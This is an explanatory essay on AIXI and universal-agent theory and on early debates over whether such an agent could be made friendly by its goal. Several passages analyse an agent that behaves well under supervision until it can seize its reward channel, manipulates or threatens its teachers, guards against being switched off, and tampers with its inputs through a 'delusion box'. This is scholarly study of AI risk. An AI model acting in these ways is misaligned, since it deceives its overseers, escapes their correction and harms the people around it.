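# Can a universal agent be made friendly by giving it the right goal?

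## What a universal agent is and what is proved about it

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings and learns to act well in them. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. It drops environments that its experience contradicts, and at each moment it takes the action with the best expected result over those that remain. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the standard example, AIXI, in 2000, and much of the later theory consists of variations on it. No computer can run AIXI, but a formula specifies it fully, so researchers can study how an extremely capable agent would behave by analyzing the formula.

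One such question is whether the agent would be good for people if its designers gave it the right goal. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007, first issued as a technical report in 2003), Hutter held that AI systems should be useful to humans. But he noted that, except in special cases, nobody knows in advance the environment in which the agent will operate or its proper utility function, the rule that assigns each outcome a number that the agent tries to maximize. His theory handles the unknown environment by averaging over all environments, and leaves the utility function to whoever supplies the agent's rewards.

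### Actions, percepts and rewards

In each cycle, an agent takes an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines (the standard idealised computers of mathematics) joined by two tapes, through which each machine reads the other's output. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

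The history is the sequence of actions taken and percepts received. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines it slightly more generally, as a rule that gives a probability for each action. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept for every history and next action. Both rules may depend on the entire past. Many working methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, assume that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Hutter's framework does not. The drawback is that no complete history occurs twice in an agent's life.

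*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the set-up with a coin game. The player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are strongly biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

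Legg and Hutter give the agent its goal through a reward signal, a single number that indicates how good the present situation is. They considered two alternatives. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining the goal in words would require an agent that already understands language. A reward signal avoids both problems. The agent always seeks reward, so its goal in the narrow sense never changes, but in the broad sense its goal is whatever the environment rewards, as when a trainer teaches an animal with treats.

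The agent should maximise the total of its future rewards, not just the next one. In a long series of chess games with a reward only for each win, an agent that looked one move ahead would see no difference between most moves and would play terribly. To keep the total finite, Hutter's basic version gives the agent a long but finite lifetime of $m$ cycles, and other versions apply a discount, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.42 now.

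A sum of rewards is one kind of utility function among many. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace it with any continuous function that assigns a number to each history, and they prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function. The agent's percepts can then consist of observations alone, without rewards. "Continuous" here means that events in the very distant future can change the number only very slightly. Without this condition, an optimal policy may not exist, as one of their examples shows. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$, with no discount for delay. Pressing one step later always gives slightly more utility than pressing now, but never pressing gives zero. No policy is best, so there is no optimal agent for this utility function.

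### The rule by which AIXI acts

It helps to begin with an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. It can draw a tree of everything that might happen, with a branch for each action it could take now. Each of these splits into a branch for each percept that might follow, and so on to the end of the agent's life. The agent then works backwards, averaging over the possible percepts, weighted by probability, wherever a percept comes next, and taking the action with the highest average wherever it has to act. Maximising and averaging have to alternate because the best action tomorrow depends on what the agent sees today.

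AIXI runs the same calculation without knowing the environment. It treats every program for a fixed universal computer as a candidate description of the world: feed the program a sequence of actions, and out comes a sequence of percepts. AIXI first lists the programs that are consistent with the history, meaning those that, given the actions it has actually taken, reproduce exactly the percepts it has actually received. It then gives each surviving program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A program of 10 bits weighs twice as much as one of 11 bits and about a thousand times as much as one of 20. Finally it builds the tree of possible futures, with the weights of the programs supplying the probabilities, and alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts down to the last cycle. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote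 the whole rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $k$ is the present cycle, $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$, and $U$ is the universal computer that runs it. The sum on the far right adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given stretch of percepts. The square bracket holds the total reward along that stretch, and the alternating maxima and sums on the left are the tree. The formula needs no separate mechanism for learning, because a program that makes one wrong prediction drops out of the sum permanently. It also needs no special treatment for random environments, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

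The starting weights form the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. It expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, in numbers. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next term after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, and its fifth value is 58. Both rules fit the data, so the only reason to prefer 10 is that "add two" is simpler. The universal prior still gives the polynomial some weight, though much less, in case the fifth term is 58.

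### Gardens and deserts

For example, suppose there are only two programs, a short one of 3 bits and a long one of 5 bits. Their raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to total 1. The agent can go left or right. If the short program describes the world, left leads to a garden and right to a desert. If the long program describes it, the garden and desert are swapped.

If the utility function gives 1 to a garden and 0 to a desert, going left has an expected utility of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so the optimal action is left. If the utility function instead gives 1 to a desert and 0 to a garden, while the programs, weights and rule stay the same, left has an expected utility of 0.2 and right 0.8, so the optimal action is right. The two agents are equally optimal, because the formula defines a policy as optimal only relative to a stated utility function and prior.

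Adding a second cycle also shows the value of alternating between maximising and averaging. The agent that likes gardens goes left. With probability 0.8 it finds a garden, concludes that the short program is right and goes left again, for a total of 2. With probability 0.2 it finds a desert, rules out the short program and goes right, for a total of 1. Its expected total is 1.8, whereas an agent that committed in advance to going left twice would expect only 1.6. The agent gains the extra 0.2 by planning to learn. AIXI gathers information only to the extent that it expects more reward from doing so, because it has no separate drive to explore.

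### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By construction, no policy has a higher expected total reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, states the claim in these terms and adds that AIXI does not obtain the highest reward in every individual environment.

No agent can do as well in every possible world as an agent that knows which world it is in. Hutter's simplest demonstration has two possible worlds. In one, choosing 0 as the first action leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and choosing 1 leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. In the other, the effects are reversed. An agent that knows which world it is in gets the maximum reward. For an agent that doesn't know, either choice leads to hell in one of the two worlds, and it can never recover. Intelligence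 doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in before its first action.

Evidence can also mislead. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has settled on yes, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive by luck, but yes was still the right decision on the information available. AIXI is optimal in this sense. This matters to anyone who hopes to rely on such an agent, because the guarantee covers the quality of its decisions given what it knows, not what actually happens.

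Hutter states in his paper that AIXI is "universally optimal", but he labels the statement a claim and admits that it is hard even to specify which stronger property to expect. He did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He presents this as a minimum requirement for any candidate. He also showed that AIXI's predictions converge on the true probabilities for the actions it takes. They need not become accurate for actions it never tries, so an agent with false expectations about an untried action may avoid it indefinitely.

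Later work made this gap precise. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the standard is that an agent's shortfall from the best achievable value should eventually stay below some small number ε in every environment of the class. Kim and Lee recount that Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, AIXI included, meets this standard for any ε below one quarter. Kim and Lee then constructed an agent, AIQI, that meets it for arbitrarily small ε. AIQI predicts the return that will follow each available action, without modelling its environment, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability it acts at random instead, which keeps it from giving up on options too early. Their proof assumes that the true pattern of returns is among the hypotheses AIQI considers. Meulemans and colleagues note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*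 (2025) that a badly chosen universal prior, which sets AIXI's starting weights, can also stop AIXI from ever converging on optimal action.

### A scale of intelligence with AIXI at the top

Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a definition of intelligence. Informally, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

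The sum runs over the set $E$ of all computable environments μ whose total reward can never exceed 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore get the most weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the rest. A crude program scores higher just by keeping a table of which action tends to bring a reward after each observation, since it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because it maximises the same quantity.

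Genewein and colleagues use the score, which others now call Legg-Hutter intelligence, as a continuous scale. Systems at the level of a single human lie some way up it, superintelligent systems lie further up, and AIXI is the end point that real machines can only approach from below. They caution that AIXI is a learning procedure that starts from nothing, so it should be compared with a training method, not a finished model. They add that a specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks becomes very broad. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world, or reason correctly about another agent like itself. Meulemans and colleagues have extended the theory to agents that can.

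The reward function is part of the environment, and this is the feature of the score that matters most for friendliness. The sum includes environments that reward curing diseases and others that reward spreading them, weighted only by the complexity of each environment's program. A high score therefore indicates skill at obtaining reward, whatever the reward is for, and nobody could infer from the score alone what the agent would do with that skill.

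### AIXItl, the version with limits

AIXI is incomputable, not just slow to compute. Hutter wrote in 2012 that its actions are limit-computable, which means that some program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody could tell when it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that by default AIXI is not even limit-computable, because an approximation may waver for ever between two actions that are almost equally good. The paper also showed that an agent which accepts any action within ε of the best is limit-computable, even with an infinite horizon.

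AIXItl is Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, meaning that it has limited computing time and memory. It is compared only with programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps of computation per cycle. In every cycle, each program must output an action and an estimate of the total reward it will go on to collect. A program could get its action chosen by overestimating, so Hutter admits only programs that can be formally proved never to overestimate, by a proof of at most some maximum length. Before its first action, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to that length and keeps the programs that pass. In every cycle it then runs all the remaining programs, sets the estimate to zero for any that exceeds its time limit, and performs the action of the program with the highest estimate.

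AIXItl is provably at least as intelligent, in an "effective" sense, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. "Effective" means that the comparison uses provable estimates of expected reward rather than its true value. The estimates can never be too high, so each one is a guaranteed minimum. A program that acts brilliantly but cannot justify its actions in time gets no credit, which Hutter acknowledges as a limitation. He also points out that control may pass from one program to another in the middle of a plan, as when a new player takes over someone else's chess game.

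AIXItl's computing time per cycle is of the order of $2^l \cdot t$. A limit of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, already allows some $10^{30}$ programs, all of which might have to run before every action. The initial search through proofs grows exponentially with their length, and Hutter expects it to take far more computation than running the agent afterwards. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a contributor to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence judged the work more exciting in theory than in practice. Nobody has built AIXItl, but researchers have built looser approximations. One uses a data-compression method to predict and a sampled search through the tree of possible futures to choose its actions. According to Hutter, it learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and Pacman without being given the rules.

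An agent with a finite program and a finite running time, AIXItl, can have the same general type of guarantee as an uncomputable universal agent, so results about universal agents are not limited to uncomputable ones. Its guarantee also depends on the goal in the same way. AIXItl checks proofs about expected reward, so a designer who wanted it to pursue another goal would first have to state that goal in formal logic.

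### Three questions about a friendly goal

A friendliness objective is a utility function that its designers intend to rank outcomes by how good they are for people. If a continuous function of this kind replaced the reward sum, the same mathematics would apply, and no other agent could achieve higher expected utility, as measured by that function, than the resulting agent. Whether that agent would be friendly depends on the answers to three separate questions.

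In the toy example the utility function received the word "garden", but an agent like AIXI receives no such words. Its utility function applies to histories, which are strings of actions and percepts. A friendliness objective would therefore have to assign a number to every possible stream of camera images and other signals, with higher numbers for better lives. Wyeth and Hutter show what kind of function the mathematics allows and suggest that a utility function that users can specify may be desirable for safety, but they do not propose one that captures human welfare.

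AIXI maximises its reward, a number it receives through a channel, and this may not lead it to pursue what its designers meant. The people who send the reward intend it as a sign that something good has happened, but the number can be high when nothing good has. The most drastic case is wireheading, where an agent obtains high reward by altering the signal or its source. Hutter imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot in human society, and listed as an open problem whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He also listed the question of whether agents that purely maximise reward would become egoists, psychopaths and killers or would be friendly, and said only that much probably depends on the agent's upbringing.

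The mailing-list contributor wrote of the mathematical definition of intelligence that "It doesn't always matter exactly what the quantity being maximized is". This is true of the construction, since the same procedure works for any quantity of the right form, but the goal did affect behaviour in the toy example, where exchanging one utility function for the other reversed the action. Now suppose the agent could consult a map, without giving anything up, before its only choice between left and right. It would then be certain of reaching the place it prefers, and its expected utility would rise from 0.8 to 1. This is true whether the agent likes gardens or deserts, so both agents would read the map first and act differently only afterwards. If control over resources or people is useful for as many purposes as a map is, agents with very different goals might behave alike for a long time, and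 in ways that people would not welcome. Wyeth and Hutter consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power even to its creators' detriment, whatever form of reward those creators chose to give it.

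## The first dispute over a friendly universal agent, 2003 to 2006

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose team was building a system called Novamente, was the mailing-list contributor who held that it does not always matter what an intelligent system maximises. In 2003, on the same list, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how to make a very capable AI moral. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, and worked on what he called Friendly AI. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. Yudkowsky proposed to test Goertzel's plan by imagining it applied to AIXI.

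### AIXI as an acid test

Goertzel meant to teach an AI morality through experience. Programmers would reward good behaviour and correct bad behaviour, starting from an informal theory of AI morality and improving it as they learned from the growing system. When Yudkowsky summarised the plan in roughly these terms, Goertzel called the summary almost right, but said that he was much less certain than it implied, and that experiments might yet show that a systematic theory was necessary. The plan depends on teachers having time to notice their mistakes. In an earlier message on "friendly AI" research, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel expected an AI to improve slowly, within an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky expected the change to be very fast.

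He objected that some mistakes give no warning. He imagined a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve only at a steady, linear rate. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it when it fails to cooperate. While the AI depends on the programmer for information and can't resist punishment, cooperation does serve its interests, so it cooperates, just as the programmer's theory predicted.

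Later in Yudkowsky's story, the AI becomes intelligent enough to find two errors in what it has learned. It realizes that its growth is not linear and that a superintelligence gains more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them. By then it also understands deception, because any explanation of why self-interested parties cooperate has to include the cheating they must guard against. The AI offers to design a much better antibiotic if the programmer lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later it has converted the solar system into computers. Yudkowsky called this a silent catastrophic failure.

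A calculation with invented numbers shows why AIXI would behave this way. Suppose an obedient agent receives an average reward of 0.8 per cycle from its teachers, and an agent in control of its own reward channel would receive 1. If it tries to seize the channel and fails, it receives 0 from then on. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$ per cycle. While $p$ is below 0.8, the optimal action is to obey, and an agent that expects its chances to improve will wait even longer. Once $p$ is high enough, the optimal action is to try to seize the channel, even though the agent's utility function and decision rule have not changed. Until then, it could behave like an agent that cared about its teachers, so they could not tell which kind they had by observing more good behavior.

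Yudkowsky chose AIXI for the test because its formula is complete, so nobody could add a feature to it in the middle of an argument. When he criticised an unfinished design, its inventor could always answer that some future feature would deal with the problem. He complained that Bill Hibbard, another participant in these debates, had answered an objection to reward-based training by appealing to temporal credit assignment, the methods by which a learner works out which earlier actions earned a later reward. Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to agree to accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's training strategy would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and that Goertzel had missed this. Goertzel could go on developing Novamente, but he would have to admit that he was not yet ready to create an AI more intelligent than people.

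Goertzel declined. He said he had not thought hard about AIXI, and that what he noticed about it in a few spare moments revealed little about what his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better. He expected mathematical theory to become really useful only when it developed alongside practical work, and he doubted that anyone yet knew enough to formulate a systematic theory of AI morality. He agreed that the problem was deep and that a silent failure was clearly possible, but he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings to support even a rough estimate of its probability.

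Yudkowsky replied that a programmer without a theory cannot know whether a theory is necessary, because the most dangerous errors are those that experience does not correct in time. His answer on probability was weaker. He held that a moral AI must contain a long, specific body of information that has no realistic chance of arising by accident, but he based this on unpublished work. He also conceded that nobody could formally prove the failure in any given case, because the failure depends on the mistakes people make. A participant in a 2012 forum debate added that proving AIXI would act against human wishes would require a formal statement of those wishes, which nobody has.

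The test shows that good behaviour under supervision does not prove that an agent has a good goal, for any agent that maximises reward and plans far ahead. Goertzel was right that the test gives no probability of disaster for Novamente. Whether it applied to Novamente at all depended on how closely that system would resemble a reward maximiser.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the same period Yudkowsky issued a separate challenge titled "Breaking AIXI-tl". He claimed to know a fair, physically possible task that people could solve easily but AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI, could not. Shane Legg guessed that the task involved Gödel statements, which are true but unprovable within a given formal system if that system is consistent. Yudkowsky said it did not, arguing that after a few punishments for wrong answers AIXItl would learn how the examiner assigned truth to such statements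 and would probably do better than people.

His example was a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. In a typical version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But two exact copies in identical situations will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each. A person who recognises this has a reason to cooperate.

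Yudkowsky thought AIXItl would defect because it cannot recognise the symmetry. It treats its own action as a free choice and everything else as the output of some program within its limits. Its copy is not such a program, because AIXItl needs far more computing time than it allows the programs it considers. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each receives 1.

Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXItl still holds despite this example, because it compares agents in the same environment. In the challenge, each contestant plays against its own copy, so AIXItl and the human face different opponents. Yudkowsky defined success purely as reward and said explicitly that the challenge did not concern friendliness. An AIXItl that solved it would get more reward but would not be any friendlier. He used the challenge to establish his credibility, reasoning that if he had found a flaw others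 could check, they had some reason to trust conclusions of his that they could not yet check.

Later discussion traced the flaw to the theory's separation of an agent from its world. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* explains that only percepts and actions can cross the barrier between them, whereas a real machine is a physical object that its surroundings can alter. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a LessWrong post, adds a game in which a player can get another's help only by rewriting its own code as a binding promise. AIXItl cannot rewrite its code, so it loses. One commenter proposed letting the machine treat each output of AIXItl as a new program, run that program, and then restore AIXItl from a backup. The post's author thought some such variant could probably work, but considered it a backwards way to study self-modification.

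In the same discussion, the post's author agreed with a critic that an AIXI with physical sensors would tamper with its own input channel to get higher rewards. But he maintained that it would make no effort to protect the memory chips it ran on, because its formula assumes that it will go on choosing its actions as before. The critic disagreed, arguing that AIXI could learn from experience that a machine in the world behaves just as it does.

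### Keeping a goal and choosing one

An AI that can rewrite itself might lose its goal. To address this danger, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change increases expected utility. In 2004 Yudkowsky was looking for a way to stop such a machine from corrupting its theorem verifier, the part that checks the proofs. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, answered that a careful choice of axioms would be enough. The axioms could let the machine replace the verifier only after proving that the new one accepts exactly the same proofs and is faster.

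Wei Dai then pointed out that the designers write the utility function into the axioms, so if they define it carelessly, the machine will preserve their error, a problem that no verifier could solve. He did not see how anyone could define it safely for a general AI, and said the Gödel machine had inherited this problem from AIXI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, agreed that this summed up the whole problem of Friendly AI, though he doubted that a Friendly AI had to use a utility function. He also doubted that the axioms would be easy to find. Ordinary mathematics can prove that a shortcut always gives the right answer, but he knew of no formal system for proving that a shortcut will probably be worth using.

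Three months later, Yudkowsky (2005) turned the distinction into a research programme in *Technical definitions of FAI*. He defined friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant, meaning a property that an AI provably keeps however often it improves itself. He added that such a proof does not make the invariant a good one, and gave AIXI as an example. Suppose someone builds a self-improving AIXI and proves that it will always maximise its reward channel. The AI might redefine "reward channel" to mean an internal counter that it can increase at will, instead of the big green button its builders had in mind. If the counter fits the formal definition, the theorem still holds but is useless.

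Yudkowsky wrote that even if everything worked exactly as Hutter specified, AIXI would reshape everything within its reach to keep its reward at the maximum, with no regard for human lives. The proof would also hold in this case.

He divided the work into four problems. Researchers had to describe a class of invariants that a self-improving system could provably keep, design a system that proves it keeps a given one, find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and intend something good. For the translation, he wanted the AI to examine the whole process that created it, including its programmers' fallible reasoning, and to report anything a person would call a mistake, rather than rely on a programmer's hope that the code matched the idea. He would have accepted about 90% confidence in this step, though he wanted near-certainty for the hardware. He admitted that he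 was still working out how to do it.

### Human smiles and molecular smiley faces

In a 2001 article, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested building a superintelligent machine that could recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and using that happiness as its reward. In 2003 he objected that the Singularity Institute's approach left the choice of values to programmers, so that wealthy organisations could choose whatever values they liked, and that it ignored the political process. Yudkowsky (2003) quoted and answered this criticism in a reply on "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis".

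Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure in a 2006 draft book chapter. In a first reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that many researchers made similar mistakes and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published the idea. The
chapter discussed whether an AI trained to value smiles would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a human face, which even simple neural networks could learn to do.

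Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone intended. Any computer can tell a smiley from a smile because their pixels differ, but no image contains a label that puts it in the category "good". He gave the example of an AI trained on three pictures of smiling people, labeled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled bad. Later it encounters new smiles, and also smileys, galaxies and microscopic factories. The rules "human smiles are good" and "human smiles and smileys are good" both fit all fifteen training pictures, so even a more intelligent AI could not tell from those pictures which rule was intended.

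A universal prior would favour the simpler rule, as it would for the number sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. That works well for predicting nature, but the simpler rule may not be the one the trainers meant.

By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper he replaced built-in recognition of happiness with two layers of learning. The AI would first learn what happiness is, with human agreement as its reward, and would then learn to act in ways that produce it. Answering Yudkowsky on *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) argued that people constantly rely on shared classifications and so know what others mean. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn these classifications too, including the almost unanimous view that a tiny smiley is not a human being. He also added safeguards against obvious perverse outcomes. For example, the AI would count every dead person as maximally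 unhappy, so that it could not raise average happiness by killing unhappy people.

Yudkowsky saw the same gap in the new version. He argued that an AI rewarded for signs of agreement might fill space with microscopic loudspeakers repeating "Yes! Good job!" A superintelligence would probably know what people mean by happiness, as Hibbard argued, and AIXI, as a near-ideal predictor, could presumably forecast their answers to any such question. But AIXI uses its knowledge to increase its reward, and understanding what the teachers meant would not make it pursue the same goal. Yudkowsky's picture example establishes only that training data can be consistent with a wrong rule, not how often a real learning method would choose one. Hibbard fairly objected that reinforcement learning is a problem with many possible solution methods, some still unknown. The quarrel continued in public, and *Magical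 Categories*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, quotes Hibbard's remark that Yudkowsky preferred drama to reason.

### Legg's doubts about proof

The two men also disagreed about what to aim for. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever, and thought that "more likely" was about the best anyone could achieve. In 2006 Legg went further and sketched a proof that provable friendliness is impossible. The sketch failed, as the blog Nintil recounted ten years later in a post that was itself sceptical of Friendly AI.

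A related result in Legg's doctoral thesis did hold. He proved that any computable method able to predict very complex sequences must itself be complex, and that beyond a certain level of complexity, mathematicians cannot find such methods by proof, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The *Nintil* post suggested that a similar theorem might rule out provably friendly AI. A commenter there objected that if nobody can prove a program is powerful, then nobody can prove it is both powerful and safe, but someone might still prove that it is safe *if* it is powerful. AIXI suits this kind of conditional proof because its definition grants it unlimited computing power. The commenter added that engineers never prove with certainty that a laptop will not catch fire, and that similar confidence in an AI's safety would already be impressive.

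In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky replied to Legg that making an AI friendly is the same design problem as making it intelligent, with the unstable solutions ruled out. That is hard to reconcile with AIXI, whose formula accepts any reward its environment supplies.

### Hutter's view of his own agent

Hutter had raised the danger in print before most of these exchanges. In the closing discussion of his technical report, repeated in his 2005 book, he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He regarded this as a general social problem that any successful AI would cause, not just AIXI. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might interfere directly with its reward signal. He thought it would probably resist doing this, as most people avoid hard drugs, because interfering was unlikely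 to help it survive in the long run.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) briefly answered a list of questions about how AIXI would behave. He thought it would probably listen to a teacher, and would probably also manipulate or threaten one to get more reward. He thought it would probably not hack its reward system, because death would leave it with little total reward. He left open whether such an agent would be friendly.

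In the article, Hutter also argued that the original goal might matter little in the end. AI systems would build further AI systems, and people would eventually lose control of the process. Resources would become scarce, and systems that sought resources would outcompete those with other goals, whatever their first designers had intended. The successful systems would limit their hostility only where that served their own interests. This argument depends on selection among many competing agents, and Hutter allowed that a world with a single agent could be quite different and more peaceful.

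In a reply to a critic of the Singularity Institute that same year, Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to realise, after talking to the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied saying this, but the only source for his denial is a forum comment whose writer had contacted him and quoted his email: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky agreed to let the exchange be published. He suggested that Hutter tended to unconvince himself, but accepted that his own memory might be wrong. He recalled that Hutter had responded to the concern by proposing a version of AIXI that discounted the future so steeply that it would keep pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance within five seconds. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues remembered overhearing a similar conversation, but with Schmidhuber. Hutter's published writing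 supports the idea that AIXI would use manipulation and threats, but not that it would kill.

In print, the two men disagreed mainly about whether an agent that controls its own reward would shorten its life. Hutter's comparison with drugs rests on the assumption that it would. Drugs harm people partly by damaging their ability to look after themselves, but an agent that fixes its reward signal at the maximum need not lose its ability to plan. It would still have reason to guard its power supply and stop anyone from switching it off, since every further cycle brings more reward. If the agent can still plan, concern for survival would not deter it from tampering and would give it a motive to act against anyone who might undo the change. To settle the point mathematically, researchers needed a model in which the agent can alter its own inputs. Ring and Orseau supplied one in 2011, using a device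 they called the delusion box.

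## Agents that can reach their own reward channel, 2011

The original theory of universal agents assumes that an agent receives exactly what its environment sends. Ring and Orseau dropped this assumption in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) to see how agents modelled on AIXI would behave. Mark Ring worked at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland, and Laurent Orseau at AgroParisTech in Paris.

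They first described a common mistake in choosing rewards. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the robot will soon find that turning in circles is the best policy. The reward signal in this example works as built. But an agent in the real world will probably control much of its immediate surroundings, including the equipment that delivers its inputs, so an intelligent agent is likely to find a way to change the signal itself.

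### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. In the model, the world has two parts. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense, and the box stands between it and the agent. Each of the agent's actions also has two parts. One is an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, which affects the inner environment. The other is a program $d_t$, which the box applies to the inner environment's output $o^e_t$ to produce the observation $o_t$ that the agent receives:

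$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with one that changes every reward to the maximum, or every camera image to a picture of a garden. For simplicity, the inner environment cannot read the program.

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. A world with a delusion box is just another computable environment, so a universal agent can learn about the box from experience. LessWrong (2020) points out the similarity to Yudkowsky's 2005 argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. Ring and Orseau also tested agents that do not seek reward.

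### Four agents with one decision rule

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four universal agents. They all choose actions as AIXI does and differ only in their utility function and their horizon, which sets how much each future step counts.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward received, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
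| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations so far satisfy a fixed goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All steps, but each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for correctly predicting the next observation, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the less prior weight remains on environments that fit the history | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

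AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the usual universal prior. Each agent has an informed counterpart, which already knows which environment it is in and serves as the standard of optimal behaviour. Ring and Orseau expected the learning agents to end up acting like their informed counterparts, but they did not prove it. Lattimore and Hutter proved the same year that no deterministic policy comes reliably close to the best achievable value in every environment, so this expectation cannot be taken for granted.

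### When the reward-seeker uses the box

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on $P$, the probability it assigns to the box existing. Let $r$ be the average reward it would get from honest work in a world with a box.

Using the box is worth at least $P$, because it brings a reward of 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 if it does not. Honest work is worth at most $P \cdot r + (1-P) \cdot 1$, since it brings $r$ if the box exists and cannot bring more than 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

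$$P > P r + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it yields 0.9. The threshold rises because an agent that already gets a high reward has less to gain, so it needs to be surer.

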